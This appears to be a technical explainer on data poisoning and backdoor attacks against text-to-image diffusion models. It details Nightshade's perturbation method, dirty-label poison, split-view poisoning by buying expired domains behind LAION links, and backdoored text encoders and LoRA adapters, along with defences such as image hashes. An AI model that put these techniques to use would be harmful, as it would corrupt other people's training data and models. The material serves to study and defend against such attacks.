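# Data poisoning attacks on diffusion models and their latent representations

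## How a latent diffusion model is trained and where it can be attacked

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates images from written prompts. Companies and research groups train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, which they collect from the web with little human inspection. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants images, captions or both in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a chosen way. A poisoned model might draw a cat whenever the prompt mentions a dog, or put a company's logo on objects when nobody requested it. Related attacks instead alter the weights (the learned numbers) of one of the networks inside the generator.

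Most widely used image generators are latent diffusion models, which remove noise step by step from a compressed representation of an image, called the latent, rather than from its pixels. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) divides such a model into an image encoder, a process that adds noise, a denoiser that removes it guided by a prompt, and a decoder that turns the denoised latent into an image. A text encoder converts the prompt into a form the denoiser can use.

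### One photograph on its way through training

A training example might be a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog running on a beach". The image encoder turns the photograph x into a latent z₀. This encoder is usually one half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress an image and to reconstruct it. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model of this type, an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times fewer values. The compression reduces the computation needed for training. The denoiser works from the latent and never receives the photograph itself.

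Next the training program picks a random step t between 1 and T (often 1,000) and mixes noise into the latent. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, give the standard formula, which for a latent reads:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is random Gaussian noise of the same shape as the latent, and zₜ is the noisy latent at step t. The factor ᾱₜ is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ), where each β is a small number, fixed in advance, that sets how much noise its step adds. When ᾱₜ is 0.9, the latent has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32. When ᾱₜ has fallen to 0.01, the weights are 0.1 and about 0.995, so zₜ retains very little of the dog image.

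Meanwhile the text encoder splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, c. Many models use the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to place images and their matching captions close together in one space of vectors. The denoiser ε_θ, whose weights are θ, receives zₜ, t and c and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that guess:

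L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the latent. E is the average over training pairs, steps t and noise samples. An optimiser shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers L, then repeats this with other pairs, many millions of times. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, applies the denoiser repeatedly with the c of the user's prompt, and passes the result through the decoder.

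The caption influences the image through the denoiser's cross-attention layers. In each layer, every location in the latent produces a query vector, and every token in c produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares each location's query with all the keys, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and feeds the weighted sum of the values back into that location. The patch of the latent that holds the dog can therefore draw mostly on the token "dog", and the patch below it on "beach". Xu and colleagues note that maps of these weights link words to pixels without anyone labelling the regions.

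Some newer generators replace the U-Net, the older convolutional denoiser, with a transformer, and some use rectified flow, which mixes data and noise along a straight line and trains the model to predict the difference between the two instead of the noise. Images and captions still enter the loss in the same way, so attackers can introduce poisoned data at the same points.

Those vulnerabilities follow from the squared-error loss. The guess that minimises it is the average noise compatible with a given zₜ, t and c, and the formula has no term for whether a caption is true. Suppose that some captions about dogs come with pictures of cats. At high noise levels, zₜ reveals little about the animal, so the guess depends largely on c, and the best guess is a compromise between dog latents and cat latents. How far it leans towards cats depends on the number of poisoned pairs relative to clean pairs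 with similar captions. The millions of pictures of kitchens and sunsets in the dataset affect it much less. The attack in *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) relies on that imbalance.

### Training from scratch, continued training and personalisation

Training a general model from scratch is expensive. Shan and colleagues put the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 GPU hours, or 600,000 dollars. Developers therefore often update an existing model on newly collected data, which is called continued training. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each made this way from an earlier version, and several companies update public models with data for their own purposes. Personalisation is much smaller in scale. A user fine-tunes a local copy of a model on a few images, typically 10 to 20 for an artist's style, so that the copy can reproduce one subject or style.

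| | Starting point | Data | What training changes | What usually stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Random denoiser weights | Hundreds of millions of web pairs or more | The whole denoiser | Image encoder, text encoder |
| Continued training | A finished general model | Newly collected pairs | The denoiser | Image encoder, text encoder |
| Personalisation | A finished general model | A handful of images | The denoiser, a small adapter, or the vector of a single token | Image encoder, often the text encoder; with an adapter, all the original weights |

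The adapter in the last row is usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a set of small added matrices that users can save and share as a separate file. "From scratch" is a slightly misleading name, because the developer normally takes both encoders ready-made. A fault in either encoder passes into the new model no matter how clean the image collection is.

Not every method keeps the image encoder frozen. Xu and colleagues describe REPA-E, which also updates the VAE during training, using a separate loss that pulls the denoiser's internal features towards those of a strong vision network. An attacker may tailor images to a fixed, publicly known encoder, but under REPA-E the encoder changes as training proceeds. Experiments would be needed to show whether this weakens the attack.

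### Kinds of attack and measures of success

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare character in the prompt or a small pattern in the starting noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) described itself as the first study of this risk for diffusion models. Its backdoored models produced normal pictures from clean inputs and the attacker's chosen picture from inputs with the trigger. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights directly, but poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. In the *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), the poisoned training images contain a logo, which the trained model then inserts into pictures generated from ordinary prompts. Nightshade also works without a special trigger, taking effect when a prompt contains an everyday word such as "dog".

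Poisoned pairs also differ in how easily a person can spot them. In dirty-label poison, the caption visibly fails to match the image. Shan and colleagues make it by choosing a destination concept unrelated to the targeted one, then pairing captions that mention only the targeted concept ("dog") with images that show only the destination concept (cats). A person who reviews the training pairs notices the mismatch at once, but visitors to a web page seldom do, because the false caption sits in the alt text, which browsers display only when an image fails to load.

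Clean-label poison passes review because the caption matches the picture, such as a dog captioned as a dog, while small changes to the pixels corrupt the training. A clean-label attack can also use a trigger. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack that encodes a reference image with Stable Diffusion's VAE, adds noise, and multiplies the latent by a fixed pattern that an optimisation has tied to one class. The attack targets an image classifier later trained on the generated pictures and uses the diffusion model only to make the poison.

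The attack success rate is the share of generated images that show what the attacker wanted, or that fail to show what the prompt requested. Its definition varies between studies, so two success rates of 90 per cent may describe quite different amounts of damage. Shan and colleagues use a CLIP-based image classifier and human inspection to judge success. The *Silent Branding Attack* counts the share of images in which a detector finds the logo. It also records the first epoch (one pass through the training data) after which at least one of four generated images contains the logo, which is a lenient criterion.

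The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. It is the cosine of the angle between their CLIP vectors, sometimes multiplied by 100. The score should fall after a successful attack on prompts that name the targeted concept, and it should hold steady on other prompts if the attack is narrow. If the attack has altered a CLIP text encoder, the score has to be computed with a clean copy of that encoder.

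The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A standard vision network, Inception, turns every picture into a vector. With μ₁ and Σ₁ as the mean and covariance of the real vectors, and μ₂ and Σ₂ as those of the generated ones, the distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Xu and colleagues cite 1.42 as the best result at the time of one method's publication. Because FID pools thousands of pictures, a model that has lost a single concept can keep an almost unchanged score. A good FID after an attack shows that the attack is hard to notice, which is how authors of backdoor papers tend to use it, and says little about whether the model is sound.

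Even together, the three measures can miss damage close to the target. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) reports that backdoors in the text encoder also degrade pictures for related prompts that contain no trigger. The success rate alone does not detect this semantic drift, so the paper adds a measure of it in the encoder's vectors.

### What "poisoning the encoder" can mean

Writers on this subject use similar words for three different operations.

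An attacker can alter images so that an image encoder maps them to misleading latents, without changing the encoder's published weights. For example, an altered photograph of a dog can have a latent close to that of a cat. Because the denoiser trains only on latents, it then trains on something like a cat with a caption about a dog. Nightshade works this way. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Nightshade's images as still recognisable to people and standard classifiers, while their features move towards a different concept.

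An attacker can also change the text encoder's weights. The encoder then turns a prompt containing the trigger into the vectors of some other prompt, and the denoiser draws what those vectors describe. This works even if the images and the denoiser are clean. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies an attacker who can fine-tune one or more text encoders in a model that has several, but cannot change anything else in the pipeline. Milder interventions include training the vector of one new token while leaving the rest of the encoder unchanged.

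Finally, an attacker could change the weights of the image encoder. *BAAAN* (2020) did this to stand-alone autoencoders, which then reconstructed clean images normally but turned any image with a coloured square in the top-left corner into a picture of the attacker's choice. This attack seems largely unexplored for text-to-image models. Its effect would be indirect, because a model that generates an image from text alone starts with random noise and never runs its image encoder. A corrupted encoder would cause harm during training, when it computes the latent of every training image, or in editing tools that take an image as input.

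The decoder runs every time the model generates an image. *The Stable Signature* (2023) modified a decoder so that all its images carried an invisible watermark, using fewer than 500 images and a minute on a single GPU, and left the denoiser unchanged. The watermark was a protective measure, but the method suggests how little data and computation it takes to modify this half of the VAE.

Confusing these operations leads to mistakes about defences. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* usefully groups attacks by whether they compromise the encoder or the denoiser, but its list of encoder backdoors that manipulate prompt representations includes a 2024 work by Shan and colleagues, apparently the published version of Nightshade. Nightshade has no trigger and does not change the text encoder's weights. Replacing the text encoder with a fresh copy would remove a backdoor in that encoder but would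 not remove Nightshade's effects, which are in the denoiser.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can only add training pairs. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can place a small number of images and captions in the training set and experiment on an openly available model, but has no access to the victim's training or deployment. An ordinary internet user meets that description.

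An attacker who controls the training procedure can do far more than one who can only supply data. Shan and colleagues reviewed the backdoor attacks on diffusion models that existed in 2023 and found that they assumed the attacker could modify the denoising steps or the overall training loss, and that one needed to poison half of the dataset. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes the early backdoors as data poisoning in which a small number of poisoned samples bind a trigger to a target, but that term hides the difference in access. If an attack also requires a special loss, nobody can carry it out just by posting pictures online. The attacker must be an insider, a contractor who does the training, or someone who trains a model and then gives it away.

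In a supply-chain attack, the attacker prepares a component that others download. The attacker controls every weight in the component but none of the victim's data. Users share text encoders, adapters and complete models on platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which gives attackers an opportunity. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) hides a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, with the base model frozen, and reports a success rate of 99.8 per cent. Some of these attacks need no training. *Backdoor Sentinel* cites EvilEdit, which rewrites a few cross-attention weights directly and uses no data. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) edits a version of Stable Diffusion that makes variations of an input picture. After the edit, clean inputs still produce good variations, but inputs with the trigger produce the target, a cat.

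Most of these attackers must later put the trigger into a prompt or input image themselves, or find users who will do so unwittingly. An attacker who poisons a common word doesn't have to do either, but must get the poisoned pairs into someone's dataset.

### How an outsider gets data into a web-scale dataset

One way to poison the training data is to post pictures with chosen alt text and wait for a crawler to collect them. The large public datasets start from this kind of material. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) recounts that the non-profit LAION compiled the 5.86 billion pairs in LAION-5B by extracting image links and alt text from pages that Common Crawl, another non-profit, had archived. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION also computed the CLIP similarity between each picture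 and its text. Curators of such datasets use this kind of alignment test to drop pairs that match badly. An attacker who posts poison controls both the picture and its text but cannot be sure that anyone will collect them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can replace pictures in a dataset that has already been compiled. Datasets such as LAION's consist of links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains that host the pictures expire before a user downloads them, and anybody can buy those domains and serve any picture at the listed address. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user receive different contents from the same link.

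*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. In LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, expired domains hosted 0.71 per cent of the data. An attacker with 1,000 dollars could have bought control of at least 0.05 per cent. At the domain prices of July 2023, less than 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of each dataset, which in LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. Older datasets have more data on expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. When COYO-700M was released in August 2022, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under 1,000 dollars in total.

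The buyer of a domain controls the pictures it serves but not their captions, which the published list fixes. An attacker who wants to corrupt "dog" can still search the list for captions about dogs and buy the domains behind them. A cat picture served there becomes dirty-label poison, and a subtly altered dog picture becomes clean-label poison. Both arrive after the curator's alignment test, so neither is tested unless the user repeats the test after the download.

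Carlini and colleagues also measured whether anyone still downloads these lists by buying six domains per dataset and logging the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their servers returned only error messages. To see whether fixed captions would spoil an attack, they replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases, and made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90 per cent. They did not train an image generator, so the study shows that outsiders could insert poisoned images but not how those images would affect generated pictures. They also found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. Of the domains that hosted more than ten images in one older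 dataset, only one had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was showing advertisements.

The proposed remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes. The curator publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. This blocks split-view poisoning completely, but it loses a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which seem to have failed to match because site owners had resized or re-encoded them.

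Adoption of image hashes has been patchy. The paper is inconsistent about LAION. According to one passage, the LAION datasets had hashes of image contents after the disclosure. According to the notes to its overview of datasets, the LAION-5B hashes cover only the link and the caption, which would leave the image unprotected. Three other datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes, but *DataComp* (2023) includes a SHA-256 hash for every image in its CommonPool collection and describes this as a safeguard against poisoning.

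Large image datasets are still distributed as lists of links, which leaves them open to poisoning. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that anyone who wants CommonPool's 12.8 billion samples must still crawl the web for them, and *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the owner of a link can replace the picture after the list is made. Links also stop working over time. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), a crawl of 371.8 million DataComp addresses retrieved 76.1 per cent of them. The remaining 23.9 per cent is not an estimate of how many addresses an attacker could control by buying domains, since a link can stop working while its domain still has a legitimate owner.

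There is much less evidence on the price. OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, an informal web page, repeated the search for cheap expired domains in October 2023 and concluded that many people could gain control over such datasets. No peer-reviewed study appears to have repeated the 60-dollar measurement, so the figure is best read as a 2023 price.

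## Images altered so that the encoder reads them as another concept

Before building Nightshade, which disguises its poison, Shan and colleagues tested an undisguised attack that pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This attack serves as a baseline for Nightshade because it shows the effect of mismatched captions without any change to the pixels. They released the work in 2023 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

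### The dirty-label test

Shan and colleagues attacked four models. They trained one, LD-CC, from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from the Conceptual Captions dataset, and each copy took eight days on an A100 GPU. According to them, no earlier poisoning study of diffusion models had attempted training from scratch, because of the expense. They poisoned the other three through continued training of the finished models. These were Stable Diffusion 2 (SD-V2), the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL) and DeepFloyd IF, which generates pixels directly instead of latents. For each, they mixed the poison into a random sample of clean pairs from LAION. They report the sample size as 100,000 pairs in the main text and 50,000 in an appendix, so the share of poison in the continued training data is uncertain by a factor of two.

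Shan and colleagues targeted 121 concepts: 91 objects, such as "boat" and "umbrella", and 30 art styles, such as cubism and anime. To test an attack, they prompted the poisoned model with "a photo of" the object, or with a request for a painting in the style, and generated 1,000 pictures. A CLIP-based classifier then assigned each picture to one of the 91 objects or 30 styles. The attack success rate was the share of pictures it assigned to a concept other than the target. They also recruited 185 people online, who each looked at 20 pictures and rated how accurately the prompt described each one. A picture counted as a success for the attacker if the rater chose "not accurate at all" or "not very accurate".

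Under both measures, an attack succeeds if the prompt "dog" produces a cat or an unrecognisable image. Unpoisoned models also make mistakes, so they have a "success rate" of up to 8 per cent on the CLIP measure.

In LD-CC, 500 poisoned pairs gave a success rate of 77 per cent by CLIP and 82 per cent by human raters. With 1,000 pairs, the rates rose to 92 and 98 per cent. The finished models were harder to corrupt, needing 750 pairs for a success rate of 85 per cent on both measures and 1,000 for more than 90 per cent. In SD-XL, the effect of 500 pairs was still weak, but after 1,000 the model drew cats for "dog" and cows for "car". The gap between the two settings is small considering that LD-CC trained on an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept and the finished models on 986,000.

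Styles were easier to corrupt than objects. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it, so a mislabelled style picture carries more false information.

Getting the required 750 or 1,000 poisoned pairs into the final dataset is hard for an attacker who cannot control what a crawler collects, and an alignment test catches most of these pairs. Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to need fewer pairs and to remove the visible mismatch between image and caption.

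### How Nightshade makes a poisoned image

Nightshade takes a real photograph of a dog with its real caption and slightly alters the pixels to bring the photograph's features close to those of a cat. The method adapts clean-label attacks on image classifiers. The attacker needs captioned dog pictures, an openly available text-to-image model and an unrelated concept to move the features toward.

To choose captions, the attacker encodes each candidate and the word "dog" with the model's text encoder, then computes the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. The 5,000 most similar captions form a shortlist. A caption such as "a brown dog" would probably rank above a long description of a family holiday that mentions a dog in passing. The attacker then draws captions at random from the shortlist so that a defender who repeats the procedure will not get the same ones. The ranking may have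 excluded few captions in the experiments, because Shan and colleagues report starting with only 5,000 LAION pairs.

The attacker prompts the model with "a photo of cat" to generate one picture for each chosen caption. Shan and colleagues call these pictures anchor images. They are typical of the model's output for that prompt, and they vary less than cat pictures from the web.

**Altering the photograph.** For each caption, the attacker takes the photograph x that belongs to it and one anchor xᵃ, which is then removed from the set. An optimiser searches for a change δ to the pixels of x that minimises

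‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

F is the image feature extractor of the attacker's model. In a latent diffusion model, this would most naturally be the image encoder, making F(x) the latent of the photograph. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered dog photograph and those of the generated cat image, so lowering it moves the dog's features towards the cat's.

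The second term limits how visible the change may be. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures by passing both through a trained vision network and measuring how much the network's responses differ at several layers. It combines these differences using weights that researchers fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical pictures score zero, and higher scores mean a more noticeable difference. Here, LPIPS(δ) means the score between x and x + δ. When the score is at or below the budget p, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.07, the maximum is zero and the term disappears. Above p, the penalty is α times the excess.

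To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that F produced only two numbers per picture, (4, 1) for the dog photograph and (1, 3) for the anchor.

| Version of the dog photograph | Features | Squared distance to anchor | LPIPS | Total if α = 100 | Total if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (4, 1) | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Slight change | (3, 2) | 5 | 0.04 | 5 | 5 |
| Change at the budget | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.07 | 2 | 2 |
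| Visible change | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 1.3 |

With α at 100, the optimiser chooses the version at the budget. The visible change brings the features closer to the cat's, which lowers the total by 1, but exceeding the budget by 0.03 adds a penalty of 3. With α at 10, the penalty is only 0.3, so the optimiser chooses the visible change. The attacker therefore has to make α large enough to enforce the budget. Staying below the budget doesn't lower the total, so the optimiser tends to use the whole budget.

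Shan and colleagues ran the optimiser for 500 steps on each picture of 512 by 512 pixels. This took an average of 94 seconds per picture on a Titan RTX, a high-end desktop GPU, so making 100 poisoned pictures would take a little over two and a half hours.

Only certain networks encode the altered dog as a cat. Shan and colleagues found that the changes had little effect on the features of alignment models, which match pictures to captions. They suspect that alignment models mainly capture high-level content, while the feature extractors of image generators learn to reconstruct pictures and so retain fine detail. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* examined how a network for detecting and removing such changes represents altered pictures. Pictures treated with Nightshade or Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group, still grouped by their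 visible content, and the treatment added a smaller pattern. The study describes this as a deformation of features "rather than semantic dislocation". Its detection network is not the encoder that Nightshade attacks, so the finding does not contradict Shan and colleagues.

### Why a few consistent pictures outweigh many varied ones

Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, background and lighting, and their captions mention many other things. Each image-caption pair therefore shifts the model's weights in a somewhat different direction during training, and the shifts partly cancel. Shan and colleagues built Nightshade to avoid this cancellation. Its captions concentrate on one word, and its anchor images are all typical examples of one destination concept.

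In a simplified calculation, 100 poisoned pairs can shift the weights as far as 10,000 clean pairs. If each poisoned pair shifts the weights by one unit in the same direction, the total shift is 100 units. If each clean pair shifts them by one unit in a random, unrelated direction, the expected total is only about √10,000, which is also 100. This exaggerates the poison's advantage, because real dog pictures have something in common and their shifts cancel less completely. The poison has another advantage when a finished model is trained further. The model already predicts the noise in ordinary dog pictures fairly well, so these produce small corrections, while poisoned pairs produce large errors and hence large corrections.

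The results with Glaze fit this account. Glaze also alters a picture's pixels to shift its features, but does so to protect an artist's style from imitation. When Shan and colleagues adapted it to attack a concept, they needed 800 poisoned pictures, about as many as for the dirty-label attack, so shifting features was evidently not enough to reduce the number needed. One likely reason is that Glaze shifts each artwork's features towards those of the same artwork in another style, with most of the composition intact. The targets then vary as much as the artworks do, and the poisoned pictures interfere with one another just as clean ones do.

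If this is right, Nightshade is effective mainly because of its choice of captions and anchors, and altering the pixels serves to hide the poison. An attacker who skipped the alteration and posted the generated images of cats with the chosen captions should do about as well with as few pairs, though an alignment test would catch many of those pairs. Shan and colleagues say that the altered photographs have the same poisoning effect as the anchors they replace, but they do not publish success rates for the unaltered anchors. They also do not vary the captions, the destination concept and the use of generated anchors one at a time.

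In one of their additional tests, they allowed captions that were close in meaning to the targeted concept but did not contain the word for it, mainly to spread the damage to related concepts. The attack's success rate on the targeted concept in SD-XL fell by only one or two percentage points. The captions apparently need to have similar meanings but don't all have to use the same word.

### How often the attack succeeds

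With 50 poisoned pictures, Nightshade reached a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent. With 100, SD-XL drew mostly the destination concept, and the CLIP measure was 85 per cent in one set of tests. With 200, success exceeded 84 per cent in all four models. Shan and colleagues give the SD-XL figure for 200 pictures as 96 per cent in one place and 91 per cent in two others, without explaining the difference. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison with the dirty-label attack, which needed at least five times as many pictures.

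The success rate understates the damage because the classifier accepted some badly malformed pictures as correct, including dogs with six legs and misshapen cars. Shan and colleagues asked their raters whether the pictures the classifier had accepted were usable. The raters judged 40 per cent of them usable when the training data contained 25 poisoned pictures, and only 20 per cent when it contained 50. A model can therefore become nearly useless for a concept while the classifier still accepts most of its pictures.

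Adding other words to the prompt doesn't avoid the attack. Shan and colleagues wrote more than 300 prompts for each concept, varying the object's setting, viewing angle or colour, or asking for a painter's style. The attack's success rate in SD-XL stayed between 89 and 91 per cent. They also took prompts of more than 30 words from a public showcase of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and rewrote them to include the targeted concept. The success rate for these prompts remained above 80 per cent.

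They also compared SD-V2's cross-attention maps, which link words to regions of a picture, for two objects before the attack and after training on 200 poisoned pictures. In the clean model, the map for "hat" outlined a hat. In the poisoned model, it outlined a banana, the destination concept, and the map for "handbag" outlined a fork. The word now guides the region where the wrong object appears, so the denoiser is still using the word. The maps do not show which part of the denoiser changed. A change in the denoiser outside cross-attention could also produce a banana, and the map for "hat" would then probably outline it because it is the main object in the picture.

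### Attacks made with a different model

In these tests the attacker computed F with a clean copy of the model that the victim then trained. A real attacker may not know which model the victim will train, so Shan and colleagues also made poison with each of the four models and tested it against all four, using 200 poisoned pictures each time. The table gives the success rates as measured with CLIP.

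| Victim's model | Poison made with LD-CC | Poison made with SD-V2 | Poison made with SD-XL | Poison made with DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| SD-V2 | 76% | 87% | 85% | 81% |
| SD-XL | 72% | 78% | 91% | 80% |
| DeepFloyd | 79% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

Success fell when the poison was made with one model and used against another, but never below 72 per cent. SD-XL was the best model for making poison. Shan and colleagues attribute this to its higher quality, which they think gives it features that other models share. LD-CC, which was trained on far less data, made the least effective poison against the finished models.

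Among the three finished models, poison made with another model succeeded most often on DeepFloyd, averaging 85 per cent, against about 81 for SD-V2 and 77 for SD-XL. Yet DeepFloyd works on pixels and has no VAE whose latents an attacker could shift. If the attack depended on fooling a VAE, DeepFloyd should have been the hardest of the four models to poison.

### Is the image encoder the weak point?

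Several studies of picture editing have concluded that adversarial changes to a picture mainly exploit the image encoder and barely affect the denoiser. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined three tools that alter pictures to stop others from editing or imitating them with a latent diffusion model. One of them, PhotoGuard, moves a picture's latent towards that of a target picture, much as the first term of Nightshade's formula does.

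Xue and colleagues found that the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels, measured on a common scale. When they passed altered latents straight to the decoder, skipping the denoiser, the results already showed the blurring or false patterns that appeared in the edited pictures. They also tried to attack the denoiser by changing the latents directly, but its noise predictions remained reasonable even with nearly ten times the budget they allowed for pixels.

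A latent model receives altered pictures only through its encoder, so a model without one makes a useful comparison. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked three latent models and three that work on pixels, including the first two stages of DeepFloyd. With full access to each model, they altered pictures to increase its error in predicting noise. They then edited the pictures with SDEdit, which adds some noise to a picture and has the model remove it, producing a variation of the original. They computed the FID of the edited pictures against a set of relevant real pictures. The table shows the results for their largest alteration, which could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255.

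| Model | Works on | FID after editing clean pictures | FID after editing altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-256 | Latents | 131 | 220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 86 |

Edits by the latent models degraded severely, while those by the pixel-based models hardly changed. DiT-256 uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, so the type of denoiser does not explain the difference. Two stronger attacks from earlier work also failed on the pixel-based models.

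Xue and Chen point out that a denoiser trains on pictures covered in random noise, and that a small alteration gets lost in it. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a change of 16 steps is about 0.125. At a timestep where ᾱₜ is 0.5, the formula for adding noise in the previous section multiplies both the picture and the noise by about 0.71. This shrinks the alteration to about 0.09, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.71, roughly eight times as much. An encoder that first enlarged the alteration tenfold would bring it up to roughly the size of the noise.

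Later work supports part of this conclusion and limits another part. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, apparently a revised version of the same study, adds attacks designed for pixel-based models and reports that these fail too. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) studied personalisation instead of editing and attacked latents directly. In experiments it describes as small-scale, attacks lost much of their effect when they could not use the VAE encoder's gradients.

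*Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a successful attack on pixel-based models. Earlier attacks tried to raise the error of the denoiser's final output. This one altered the picture so that the U-Net's internal features moved away from those of the clean picture, which disrupted SDEdit on pixel-based models as well. The main tests used small models that each generate one kind of picture, such as churches or faces, so the attack's effect on a large text-to-image model like DeepFloyd remains an open question. Still, the result shows that the robustness in Xue and Chen's table applies to particular attacks and is not a general property of pixel-based models.

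Nightshade succeeded on DeepFloyd in a different kind of test from Xue and Chen's. Xue and Chen gave an altered picture to a trained model, whose weights stayed fixed, and examined the edited version. Shan and colleagues trained the model on altered pictures and then gave it only text. A model might edit a single altered picture well and still learn something false from 200 of them. Xue and Chen also capped the change in each colour value, whereas Shan and colleagues capped the LPIPS score. Xue and Chen did not test Nightshade, and they used Glaze only to see whether a pixel-based model could remove its alterations.

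These differences make the two results compatible, but they do not explain how Nightshade works on DeepFloyd. In a latent model the denoiser trains on the misleading latent instead of the photograph. DeepFloyd trains on the pixels themselves. It receives a photograph that still looks like a dog, with a caption about a dog, and the loss rewards it for reproducing that photograph. It ought to learn to draw dogs, perhaps with a faint texture. (The dirty-label attack on DeepFloyd raises no such puzzle, since the cats are there in the pixels.)

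DeepFloyd's resolution makes the result even more surprising. Its first stage, which determines what the picture shows, works at 64 by 64 pixels, while Nightshade alters pictures at 512 by 512. Shrinking a picture that much typically blends each 8-by-8 block of pixels into one, which removes most fine detail and presumably most of the alteration.

Shan and colleagues do not say what F stands for in DeepFloyd, or which of its stages they trained. They may have used features from inside its U-Net. Shih and colleagues' attack suggests that small alterations to an image can shift such features. If an altered image of a dog produced cat-like features, training could connect those features with the word "dog". But that would not explain why poison made with the encoders of SD-V2 and SD-XL worked on DeepFloyd in 86 and 90 per cent of cases, respectively.

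A high success rate could also mean that the attack damages the model's pictures without switching one concept for another. The measure counts every picture that the classifier does not label as the targeted concept, so a model that drew damaged or unrecognisable dogs would also score highly. The pictures of cats and cows that Shan and colleagues print as evidence of a switch come from SD-XL, a latent model. To distinguish a switch from damage in both types of model, someone would have to train a latent model and a pixel-based model on the same altered photographs and count how many of their pictures show a cat. Neither Shan and colleagues nor the editing studies report that count.

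## How many poisoned images are needed and how far the damage spreads

A hundred poisoned images are a tiny fraction of a dataset of 600 million, but Shan and colleagues argued in 2023 that the attacker can ignore most of the dataset, because poisoned images aimed at "dog" compete only with clean images whose captions mention dogs or something close to them. They call the scarcity of such clean images concept sparsity.

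### How rare a single concept is

Shan and colleagues measured how few images each concept has in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B that developers often use to train image generators. They counted 600 million image-caption pairs and 22,833 valid English words in the captions, and treated every noun as a concept. More than 92 per cent of these concepts were each associated with less than 0.04 per cent of the images, or fewer than 240,000. Even "dog" was associated with only about 0.1 per cent of the images.

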